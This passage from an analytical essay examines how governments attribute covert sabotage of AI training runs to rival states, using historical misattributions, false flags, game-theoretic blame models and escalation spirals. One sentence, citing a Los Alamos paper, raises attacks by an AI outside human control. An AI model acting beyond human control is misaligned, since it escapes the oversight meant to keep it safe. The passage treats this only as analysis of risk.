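| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Seldom any direct trace, so officials rely on intelligence and judgement |

The answers become less certain further down the table, because code can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. Rid and Buchanan point out that intruders who are only exploring a network may break something by accident. A minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or a spy's mistake. A rival that entered a training cluster to copy the model might likewise crash the run without meaning to, and the government could then identify the rival correctly but still be wrong about its motive.

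Even the people who run such operations have disagreed about what they are. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, recalls having to help the US Air Force decide in 1998 whether these operations were part of intelligence or a new kind of warfare. The Pentagon later changed its position more than once.

Investigators often link a machine to a government by identifying a person connected to both. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike followed the online name "cpyy" to a man whose photo albums showed the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' servers checked for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake.

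A named hacker may also have acted alone. Many people blamed Russia for the 2007 attacks on Estonia's internet, but the person Estonia fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity, as Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) note in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. In other cases, states hide their part in an attack by delegating it to non-state groups, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes.

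Investigators usually need evidence from outside the damaged computers to connect a hacker with a government. In 1998 the United States discovered that intruders had been copying data from the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies. Its investigators traced the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, using intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial photographs, which they checked for new communications equipment on suspect buildings. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to identify who is behind the most sophisticated operations. An AI developer hit by one would therefore depend on its government to name the attacker.

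Secret sources make it harder to convince anyone else, though. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts doubted the American claim that North Korea was responsible until more evidence appeared, some of it from the FBI.

### Whether large attacks are easier to trace

Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones. Victims who suffer serious harm will spend more to find the culprit, and ambitious attackers have more to prepare and more chances to give themselves away. Stuxnet fits this argument well because its developers needed exact details of the equipment at Natanz and real centrifuges for testing, which few governments could have obtained. Tran (2018) likewise finds in *The Law of Attribution* that large state attacks tend to leave enough traces for experts to find their source. But this record includes only discovered attacks,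 so it probably makes large attacks look easier to trace than they are.

Covert sabotage of a training run fits the argument less well, because a small operation can do great damage. A government that had lost a $1 billion run would certainly pay for a long investigation. But the number of traces depends on what the attacker had to do, which might be only to alter one file. The attacker could rehearse on ordinary chips. At ByteDance, the accusers blame one intern for months of failures.

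Investigators could still narrow the list of suspects, because an attacker who got into a guarded cluster and evaded its tests must have known a great deal about it, and few people do. But Rid and Buchanan say that signs of hard-to-get inside knowledge should make investigators suspect an insider, and an insider might have been working for anyone, or alone.

Rid and Buchanan also list three limits on the quality of attribution: the investigators' skill, the time they have, and the attacker's sophistication. High stakes bring more skill to an investigation but can leave less time for it, since officials may have to decide on a response before it ends. Lindsay's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a serious investigation of a sabotaged run, but a weaker reason to expect a reliable answer in time.

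### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq, and Russians posing as North Koreans

In 1998 the US Department of Defense found that intruders were taking sensitive data from military computers. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq over weapons inspections, and the intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. The department's investigation, called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

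Baliga and colleagues class this as misidentification, in which the victim blames a real attack on the wrong attacker. The attack had passed through a computer in the Gulf when American officials were already thinking about war there, but nobody had framed Iraq.

Twenty years later, attackers did plant a false suspect. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, used malware known as Olympic Destroyer to attack the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, a plausible disguise because North Korea already had a reputation for such attacks after the Sony case. Baliga and colleagues also cite a US National Security Agency report that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

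Operations in which an attacker poses as somebody else are called false flags. It is hard to say how often they work, because the known cases are the ones investigators saw through. A successful false flag would be recorded as an attack by the wrong country.

*Cyber Attribution* (2020) draws on interviews with British experts about how to recognise false flags when the technical evidence may be forged. Their suggestions include putting technical and political specialists on the same team and teaching technical staff about politics. That might have helped at the Olympics, if someone had asked who else had a motive. But in Solar Sunrise the political context was misleading, because it made Iraq look guilty.

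### Whether AI makes attribution harder

Before the current generation of AI, researchers mostly thought attribution was improving. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Banks sees progress only in tracing machines, and writes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that identifying the responsible state remains difficult. Rid and Buchanan expected better detection systems to help investigators, but they also expected attackers to learn from published reports and use strong encryption more often.

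*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three authors at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is more pessimistic and warns that confident attribution could become impossible. AI might produce weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks, or flood an investigation with disinformation about who was responsible. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not test them, but the older clues could plausibly lose their value. AI agents need not work during Shanghai office hours, and a language model can write code comments in any language or imitate a known group's style. The paper also considers attacks by an AI outside human control, in which case there might be no responsible government to find.

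AI can also help investigators. Researchers at SentinelOne used it to work out the purpose of the fast16 malware. This was progress at the technical and operational levels, but it did not establish who wrote the malware. AI may therefore make sabotage easier to recognise but not much easier to attribute.

### When a victim gains by blaming someone

Some victims know who attacked them but don't say so. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately admit that it had been attacked, let alone blame Israel. Japan did not directly accuse China when China stopped exporting rare earths to it during a dispute over a fishing captain. Edwards and colleagues explain such silences with a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

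An attacker in this game is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, either because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage its position. A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable should always blame it. A victim that is unsure should blame it only when

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

Here *v* is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame can hurt it. The victim gains *g* from blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses *C* from blaming one that isn't, and loses *n* from staying silent. The rule follows from comparing the average value of blaming, *v* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *C*, with the value of silence, −*n*.

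If *g* is 2, *C* is 3 and *n* is 1, the victim should accuse somebody when *v* is above 40%. If public anger makes silence more damaging and raises *n* to 2, the threshold falls to 20%. A government under pressure at home may therefore accuse somebody sooner without learning anything new.

The game has only one possible attacker, so it cannot show when a victim will blame the wrong state. Its main lesson is that deterrence fails against an attacker that blame cannot hurt. Such an attacker will always attack, however good the victim's evidence is and however little the attack gains. The victim can only limit its own losses, for instance by calming public anger over its silence. The victim can deter an attacker that is vulnerable to blame by reducing what the attack gains or by making blame more damaging.

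A state that has openly adopted a policy of sabotaging dangerous AI projects has already defended the practice in public, so exposing one of its operations may do it little harm. The victim would have to retaliate to have much effect, and retaliation is riskier if the evidence is wrong.

### How one aggressive state shelters the others

Baliga and colleagues model several possible attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack at a time. The victim sees an imperfect signal and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. Its suspicion of each state depends on both the evidence and that state's reputation, as it does with a single suspect.

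In a hypothetical case, three rivals, A, B and C, had equal opportunities to sabotage a training run. The victim has proved that one of them did it, and the evidence fits B twice as well as it fits A or C.

| | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion if all three are equally aggressive | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Suspicion if A is four times as aggressive | 57% | 29% | 14% |

If the victim retaliates against any state it thinks is more than 40% likely to be guilty, it will punish B when the three states are equally aggressive. If A is more aggressive, the victim will punish A, even though the evidence still fits B best.

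B and C can foresee this, so they have less to fear from attacking and will attack more often. Their attacks draw some of the suspicion away from A. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one state becomes more aggressive, every other state attacks at least as often as before, and usually more. The escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the others. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would find it easier to avoid blame.

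The American defence strategy of 2018 concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues think such a focus encourages other states to attack, which in turn makes it easier for China and Russia to hide their own attacks. Plans to deter AI sabotage could repeat this mistake if they treat the AI race as a contest between only the United States and China.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

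A victim that detects more attacks but can't tell who carried them out can end up being attacked more often. Baliga and colleagues show this with an invented example in which Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. The table gives the probability of each thing Iran might see when attacked, before and after it gets better at detecting Israeli attacks.

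| | Nothing | Signs of Israel | Signs of Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, only a Saudi attack can produce signs pointing to Saudi Arabia, so Iran retaliates whenever it sees them. It also retaliates when it sees signs pointing to Israel, and it considers those signs 76% reliable. Fear of retaliation partly deters both states. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

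After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. If Israel and Saudi Arabia kept attacking as often as before, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be only 38% reliable, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks appear to come from Israel, which lowers the reliability of evidence pointing to Israel from 76% to 62%, so Iran stops acting on that too. Both states end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

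Better detection weakens deterrence here because the newly detected attacks are so easy to blame on the wrong attacker. In the model, better detection always strengthens deterrence if identification stays as accurate as before. Kellogg Insight reports that peace is more likely when states improve both together. A developer that began recording hashes of its installed files would discover more tampering, but a hash cannot show who changed a file. This would weaken deterrence only if the newly discovered cases made the evidence less clear against rivals that the government would otherwise have punished.

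Better identification can also make attacks more likely. Suppose the United States learns that only North Korea uses a certain fragment of code, though it finds the fragment in only some North Korean attacks. When the fragment is missing, the United States is less sure that North Korea attacked and less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, this raises North Korea's probability of attacking from 25% to 33%. Both examples assume that attackers know how good the victim's methods are, but they may not know this if a training cluster's monitoring system is secret.

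### A third party in an AI race

The states in this model do not care whether the victim retaliates against one of the others. This simplification is reasonable for a thief who only wants data, but not for competitors in an AI race. If the two leaders fight over a sabotaged training run, a state in third place may be able to catch up. Edwards and colleagues mention that a "mischievous third party" could undermine peace between two others.

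A false flag could turn an attack from an expected loss into an expected gain for the third state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state gains 1 from delaying one leader's project, gains another 2 if that leader retaliates against the other, and loses 4 if the victim identifies it. If it attacks without a disguise and is identified 40% of the time, it loses 0.6 on average. If a false flag leads the victim to punish the other leader half the time and lowers the risk of exposure to 20%, the state gains 1.2 on average.

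According to Baliga and colleagues, the best state to imitate is one that is known to be aggressive and whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify. When such a state attacks, the evidence tends to point to it, so planted evidence against it is more convincing.

The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a recent proposal to hold governments responsible for every attack launched from their territory. This policy would make it even easier for the third state to frame another country, since it would only have to run the attack from computers there. The teenagers in Solar Sunrise ran their attack from computers in another country without intending to frame anyone.

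There is little evidence that states frame one country for an attack on another to start a fight between them. In the Olympic and Middle Eastern cases, Russia's reported aim was to hide, not to start a fight. A third state would also need to get into a well-guarded cluster, and if the plan failed, it might have both leading states as enemies. But if the victim retaliated quickly, the deception would not have to last long.

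### The default suspect

A state that announces a policy of sabotaging rival AI projects takes the place of rival A in the example above. In the model, a state's reputation matches how often it actually attacks, but a state that has only announced a policy may be blamed for attacks by others. Prejudice could make this worse. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who learn that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it.

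The accused state can deny responsibility, but a guilty state would too, so officials who expect the same denial either way should not change their estimate of the accused state's guilt. The state could offer to open its cyber command's records, but this would expose its other operations, and the victim could still suspect that it had removed incriminating records. If the state also had spies in the victim's network who had only copied data, their discovery would make it look guiltier.

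A notorious suspect has one good defence, which is that everybody has a reason to frame it. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation run from China that had infiltrated government and commercial computers around the world. They could not rule out that another state had run it from there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags is a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate against attacks that seem to come from China. A state with a declared sabotage policy could likewise claim it had been framed, whether or not it was guilty.

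If a state consistently admitted the sabotage it committed, other governments would have some reason to treat its silence or denial about a particular attack as evidence that it was not responsible, although they could not check that it had admitted everything. But the state would have to give up the secrecy that covert sabotage depends on.

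## Why governments see enemy action behind accidents

Officials blamed foreign enemies for breakdowns long before AI. In each case below, the evidence was incomplete and officials already had a hostile state in mind, though none of the cases involves a training run.

### The battleship Maine

On 15 February 1898, the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 of its crew. Spain was fighting a rebellion in Cuba, and the United States had sent the ship partly to put pressure on the Spanish. The captain assumed an attack at once, and his first order on deck was to post sentries against boarders (Rickover 1976, *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*). Two big New York newspapers immediately blamed Spain, although most political and military leaders did not find it plausible that Spain had deliberately blown up the ship (Cox 2018, *Remember the Maine! To Hell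 with Spain!*).

Spanish investigators found no cables for detonating a mine and concluded that coal in a bunker of the USS Maine had caught fire by itself and set off the ammunition stored next to it. The US Navy's leading explosives expert also argued early on for a coal fire, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay* notes. But in March 1898 the Navy's court of inquiry decided that a mine had sunk the ship, mainly because part of the keel had bent upward into an inverted V. It did not say who had laid the mine. The court had some grounds for rejecting a coal fire, since an engineer had inspected the bunker that day and the fire alarms worked, according to its report, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. The United States and Spain were at war by the end of April.

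In 1911 the Navy built a dam around the wreck of the USS Maine and pumped out the water. The bent keel had been the main evidence that a mine sank the ship, but a new board found that the ship's exploding ammunition could have bent it without one. The board still blamed a mine, which it now placed about 45 feet further back, where a piece of the hull had folded inward.

In 1975, two Navy specialists re-examined the photographs for Rickover, an American admiral. They concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship, because a Spanish mine of the period would have mangled the hull over an area 15 to 25 feet across, whereas the folded piece had bent smoothly. Rickover thought a coal fire had probably caused it, because nobody had inspected the bunker for nearly twelve hours and the alarms were inaccurate. Cox also favours an internal cause but is less sure that it was a coal fire, because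 the coal may have been a kind that seldom ignites by itself.

Rickover doubted that an inquiry would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American or friendly port. When the French battleship Jena blew up in France in 1907, while international relations were calm, investigators found that its ammunition had exploded by accident. They were also much more thorough than the Americans had been, so politics may not explain the whole difference.

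### A Russian address in an Illinois log

In November 2011, a burnt-out water pump in Illinois was briefly mistaken for the first known case of foreign hackers destroying equipment at an American utility. After the pump broke, someone searched the control system's logs and found a login from a Russian internet address under a contractor's name (Zetter, 2012, *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*). A state intelligence centre concluded that Russian hackers had stolen the contractor's password and sabotaged the pump. Five days later, the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office repeated this as fact.

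A contractor for an Illinois water utility logged in to its system while on holiday in Russia, after the utility phoned him for advice. When a pump broke five months later, officials mistook the login for a foreign intrusion. Nobody called him to check until federal investigators arrived. The federal team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, reported no evidence of an intrusion in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011).

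The team still did not know why the pump had failed, but it could dismiss an attack because the only evidence for one was a login that had an innocent explanation. Investigators of a failed training run could likewise dismiss sabotage by finding an innocent explanation for the only clue pointing to it, even if they never found the fault.

### A space probe and an American radar

Russia launched Phobos-Grunt on 9 November 2011 to collect soil from a moon of Mars, but its engines failed to fire and it never left Earth orbit. In January 2012, Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that Russian spacecraft had suffered "unexplained" malfunctions on the far side of the globe, out of range of Russian tracking stations. He said that powerful means of influencing spacecraft existed and that he could not rule out their use, but he accused nobody. A retired general had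 already suggested that an American radar in Alaska had disabled the probe.

In *Russia's space chief says failures may be sabotage*, Isachenkov (2012) quotes a reply to the space chief, Popovkin, from James Oberg, a NASA veteran. Oberg said that spacecraft have to make a risky orbit adjustment about halfway round their first circuit, where Russia cannot monitor them. If Oberg was right, Popovkin had mistaken a gap in Russia's monitoring for a pattern of attacks. The same mistake could happen in a training cluster, where unexplained failures will be most common in the part with the poorest records.

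Suspicion over the loss of the Phobos-Grunt probe shifted to a radar on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Engineers could test this theory because it involved a specific weapon. Alexandrova reports in *Phobos-Grunt's loss due to computer error, not external factors* that they exposed electronics identical to the probe's to a simulated radar beam, and everything kept working. The official commission rejected foreign interference as the cause and found that two processors in the main computer had restarted at the same moment, which interrupted the flight program.

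Roscosmos said that charged particles from space had most likely caused the restart by corrupting the computer's memory. Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure* reports serious doubts about this explanation because such an event was so unlikely. Anatoly Zak, who runs a website on Russian spaceflight, considers it another attempt to blame something outside the project. He cites a leaked finding that a design error and a lack of ground testing caused the failure. Even if particles were responsible, the engineers had left the probe vulnerable to them. According to Scientific American, nobody had screened most of its more than 90,000 microchips for resistance to radiation. *Phobos-Grunt Failure Report Released* (2012), by Louis Friedman, who had an experiment on board, concludes that the fault was Russia's own.

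### North Korea's missiles

The North Korean case is harder to judge because the United States reportedly did have a sabotage programme. In 2014 President Obama stepped up a covert effort to disrupt North Korean missile tests with cyber and electronic strikes. Two years later, seven of North Korea's eight tests of the Musudan, a missile that could reach the American base on Guam, failed. After the last failure, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage and a search for spies. The Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken* reports that even the American agencies running the programme found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused any particular failure, because the missiles had broken up and fallen into the sea.

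The case for sabotage was largely statistical. The article cites experts who say that 5 to 10% of developmental test flights normally go wrong. If each Musudan had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more failures in eight flights would be less than one in a million. But if half of such flights normally fail, the chance is about one in 28, and if 80% fail, about one in two.

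Several analysts thought the normal failure rate was high. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, point out that missiles often fail early in a testing programme. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles* shows that North Korea's older missiles were much more reliable than those still in development. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?*, also attributes the failed launches to new designs. He adds in Task & Purpose's *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea’s Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* that about three-quarters of all North Korean launches since 2014 had succeeded.

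The failures were probably not independent either. 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016), published months before the press reported the sabotage programme, warned that North Korea was leaving itself no more than a month to analyse each failure, which would "almost guarantee repeated failure". North Korea had also apparently launched two missiles at once, so one design flaw could have destroyed both.

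Schiller and Hayes doubted that hackers could have reached the Musudan, because it may have used a mechanical guidance system from the 1960s, with no software to infect. That would not rule out tampering with imported parts, which John Schilling, an expert on the missile programme, considered an easier target. The Americans may have caused one or two of the seven failures while bad engineering caused the rest, which would fit the record just as well. Kim had good reason to look for saboteurs even if sabotage caused none of the failures.

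### What people expect to see

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that decision makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and their behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. People also fit new information to what they already believe, and overlook that evidence supporting their view may support another equally well.

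The Maine's keel, for example, could have bent in either kind of explosion, and the Illinois login could have come from a hacker or from the contractor. The Illinois analysts also assumed planning where there was none when they connected a phone call in the summer with a broken pump in the autumn.

Jervis thought it could be rational to interpret evidence in light of expectations. Scientists do it too, and Bayes' rule requires it. People go wrong when they treat ambiguous evidence as though only their own theory could explain it.

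There is good evidence that people see what they expect. In a 1949 experiment, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave students brief glimpses of playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. The students often mistook the false cards for normal ones, and they needed about four times as long to recognise them correctly as they did for normal cards.

There is less evidence that governments generally exaggerate hostility. Jervis relied on historical cases and on his impression that statesmen had feared attacks that nobody was planning more often than they had missed real ones. Nobody has a complete list of such judgements, and some famous errors went the other way, as when Stalin dismissed warnings that Germany would invade in 1941. Experiments on whether people tend to see accidents as deliberate have given mixed results. Evelyn Rosset found in 2008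 that adults judged ambiguous actions intentional more often when they had to answer quickly, but a 2012 study by Jamie Hughes and colleagues found no such general bias.

People can also miss an attack because they expect failures. Iran's engineers expected their centrifuges to break, and the accusers in the ByteDance case say the team mistook tampering for faulty storage. Jervis's hypothesis about hostility predicts more false alarms than missed attacks, but his point about expectations implies that people will make whichever mistake fits what they already believe. This may explain why Iran first blamed its own engineers and later suspected sabotage whenever something broke.

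### Who gains from each explanation

Some people who have to explain a failure benefit from blaming an enemy. Popovkin was under pressure after a series of failed launches, and he admitted that a shortage of money had led to "risky technological solutions" on Phobos-Grunt. An American attack would have moved the blame outside his agency. Rickover thinks the court of 1898 may have been drawn to an explanation that did not reflect badly on the Navy. The Maine's captain, whose career was at risk if a coal fire had destroyed his ship, attended sessions of the court and was allowed to question witnesses.

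Intelligence agencies can benefit from raising an alarm even if it is false. The Homeland Security office never corrected its report on the water pump. Its officials told Senate investigators that the report had done "exactly what it's supposed to do – generate interest", and called it a success.

The attacker may exaggerate too. The Star-Advertiser article points out that American agencies could use a success against North Korea, real or imaginary, to argue for more money. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether officials had leaked the story to spread paranoia in the missile programme or to get President Trump's attention. If a government's training run failed, false rumours that a rival had sabotaged it could therefore come from the rival's own officials.

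Other people have reasons to prefer an accident. The head of security at an AI company would much rather hear that the GPUs were defective, though the head of hardware might welcome a finding of sabotage because it would excuse the broken GPUs. The company might try to hide the failure from investors. If it could not, it might find sabotage by a foreign intelligence service less embarrassing than its own bad code, unless it feared losing customers who had trusted it with their data.

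Companies have concealed attacks by foreign states. Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell investors until September 2016. American prosecutors later charged two Russian intelligence officers over the theft, and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for the delay.

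Governments sometimes keep quiet about an enemy's attack because they do not want to have to retaliate. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. *Secret Wars* (2018), by the political scientist Austin Carson, describes how American leaders knew this but did not publicise it, partly because they feared the public would demand a wider war. A government that discovered sabotage in its leading AI project might likewise blame a technical fault. Its rival would know the truth, but its own engineers and allies might not, and other developers would not be warned.

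### Suspicion between the United States and China

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way to access or control it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and the American government had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

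The regulator published no technical proof of a backdoor. It treated a proposal in Congress as a clue to what a private company had already built, which fits Jervis's idea that governments see others as more coordinated than they are. But the suspicion had some basis. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. If H20 chips in a Chinese cluster then began to fail unusually often, engineers would suspect American tampering before they had inspected the hardware.

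American accusations in 2026 mostly concerned spying and the copying of AI models. On 26 August, the Justice Department and the FBI announced they had seized internet domains used by Chinese state hackers. The alleged targets included NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, according to The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong".

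*China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the spokesman also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing the means to disrupt it. He said the United States has never responded to this accusation. Of the accusations described here, this one comes closest to sabotage, because it concerns an ability to cause damage.

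In September, three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale through what they called "distillation". The term generally means training one model on the outputs of another. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing had ordered it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology.

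At the end of October, Beijing denied a report of a Chinese spy plot against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Euronews, *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, 2026). It called the claims "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China (Deccan Chronicle, *China Says US Using Spy Claims To Justify Technology 'Blockade'*, 2026). By mid-November the dispute had spread to export controls, after claims that a suspected spy's company had obtained banned chips (Euronews, *China warns US over chip curbs amid Nvidia row*, 2026).

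One politically important training failure, by contrast, led to no public accusation of sabotage. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had been unable to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. The failure was embarrassing because China wanted its developers to stop depending on American chips, but people blamed Huawei's immature technology.

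## How a wrong accusation can start a spiral, and what can stop it

A government that wrongly blames a rival for a failed training run may retaliate in secret without ever making the accusation public. The rival would then have a real attack to explain. Political scientists have two opposite theories about what makes such disputes escalate.

### Two theories of escalation

Robert Jervis set out both the spiral model and the deterrence model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, states make conflicts worse by punishing each other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout based on the book, a state punishes another expecting better behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the other side, which behaves worse. The first state then decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more.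 Good Authority gives the example of Germany before the First World War, which built up its navy to discourage Britain from acting against German interests. Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France.

In the deterrence model, the mistake is to give way. A state makes concessions to an aggressor, who concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the aggressor doesn't believe it will fight, goes too far and sets off a war. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A year later he invaded Poland, although Britain and France had promised to defend it.

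Historians can find cases of both, but that does not show how common either is. Jervis points out in a later article that scholars prefer to study wars and know little about how accurately states judge each other when peace holds, according to notes at adambrown.info.

The two models give opposite advice, so a government needs to know which kind of rival it faces. The MIT handout suggests that threats work best against a state that knows it has large hidden aims, because such a state is only testing whether anyone has noticed. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, or when what it gains helps it take more later. A lead in AI would help in this way because today's AI systems help build the next ones, and this favours the deterrence model. But Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage of a superintelligence project as self-defence against a bid for total power, while the project's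 owner would probably call the project legitimate and the sabotage an attack. If both sides sincerely believe they are defending themselves, threats are more likely to frighten them than to restrain them.

### From one batch of bad chips to two real attacks

Suppose the imaginary seven-week run belongs to a company in country A and failed because of defective chips. Country B had nothing to do with it. A's investigators cannot confirm a defect, but they find that B's spies had been in the network copying files. Officials conclude that B spoiled the run. They don't accuse B publicly, because their evidence is weak and they would have to reveal how they found the spies. Instead, they have hackers secretly alter the firmware in B's largest cluster so that its GPUs fail early.

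B's engineers discover the altered firmware. B's officials know they have not sabotaged A, and the company in A never announced its failure, so the attack looks unprovoked. If they already feared that A would try to stop their AI project, they take the attack as proof. B retaliates by tampering with a file in A's training software, and A's engineers find it.

A now has the hard evidence it lacked at the start. Because that evidence is genuine, investigating the second incident more carefully will not expose the original mistake. Officials would have to ask whether B would have been just as likely to attack after the firmware operation if it had been innocent until then. If so, the tampered file is not evidence about the first failure, and a government that put the probability of sabotage at 39% before should leave it at 39%. But if officials assume that B never traced the firmware attack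 to A, they will count the tampering as a second unprovoked attack and become almost certain that B also caused the first failure.

The MIT handout lists three habits of mind that lead states into this error. States underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this. The third habit does the most harm here. A assumes B knows why B's own GPUs are failing, so A thinks B is only pretending to be angry.

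B could also respond by moving its training to a hidden, heavily guarded site. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats the security dilemma as a separate source of spirals, in which a state knowingly protects itself in ways that also threaten others. This kind of spiral can continue without any misunderstanding. Even if A later found the defective chips and realised its mistake, it would still face a rival whose project it could no longer watch.

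B had not sabotaged the run, so the deterrence argument for A's firmware attack fails in this case. An official in A who believed in the deterrence model would still defend the attack, arguing that if B had got away with sabotage, it would have concluded that A either couldn't detect it or didn't dare to answer it. The official would conclude from B's retaliation that A should have hit harder. A cannot tell from the retaliation whether B is guilty, because a frightened innocent state and a determined aggressor might both retaliate.

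### When the victim never notices

Now suppose that B did sabotage the run but A blames the chips. Under the spiral model, this mistake may keep the peace. A sees no attack to avenge, and if B acted out of fear, the delay to A's project may calm B.

The deterrence model's forecast is more worrying, because missing an attack can lead to a worse crisis later even though it prevents one at the time. B cannot easily tell whether A missed an attack or chose to ignore it, so B may take A's silence for weakness and try something larger. When A eventually catches B and retaliates, B will be surprised to suffer for conduct that A had seemed to tolerate, and may not take A's warnings seriously until B has gone too far.

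### What happens when each side copies the other

Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study similar quarrels. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or attack. A player always scores higher in a single round by attacking, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both attack. A simple strategy called tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament for this game.

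Tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, works badly when players make mistakes. If A misreads one peaceful move as an attack, it attacks in the next round. B copies that attack in the round after, A copies B's, and they keep taking turns attacking. If players mistake peace for attack as often as attack for peace, half of their moves are attacks in the long run, however rare the mistakes. If they raise false alarms but never miss an attack, they eventually attack each other in every round. In this game, the attacks can stop only if a player misses one or chooses not to retaliate.

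Suppose that each side, when it believes it has been attacked, holds back instead of retaliating with probability *g*. If the supposed victim of a false alarm retaliates, the other side faces the same choice, and the exchange continues until one side holds back. The probability of exactly *n* retaliations is (1 − *g*)ⁿ × *g*, so the average number is (1 − *g*) / *g*. If each side holds back one time in three, a false alarm leads to two retaliations on average.

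Forgiveness also benefits real attackers. A rival that expects to escape punishment a third of the time will be deterred only if the harm from being punished is at least one and a half times the gain from the attack.

| Share of blows each side lets pass | Average retaliations after a false alarm | Chance of five or more | Punishment needed to deter an attack that gains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No end | 100% | 1 |
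| One in ten | 9 | 59% | 1.1 |
| One in three | 2 | 13% | 1.5 |
| One in two | 1 | 3% | 2 |

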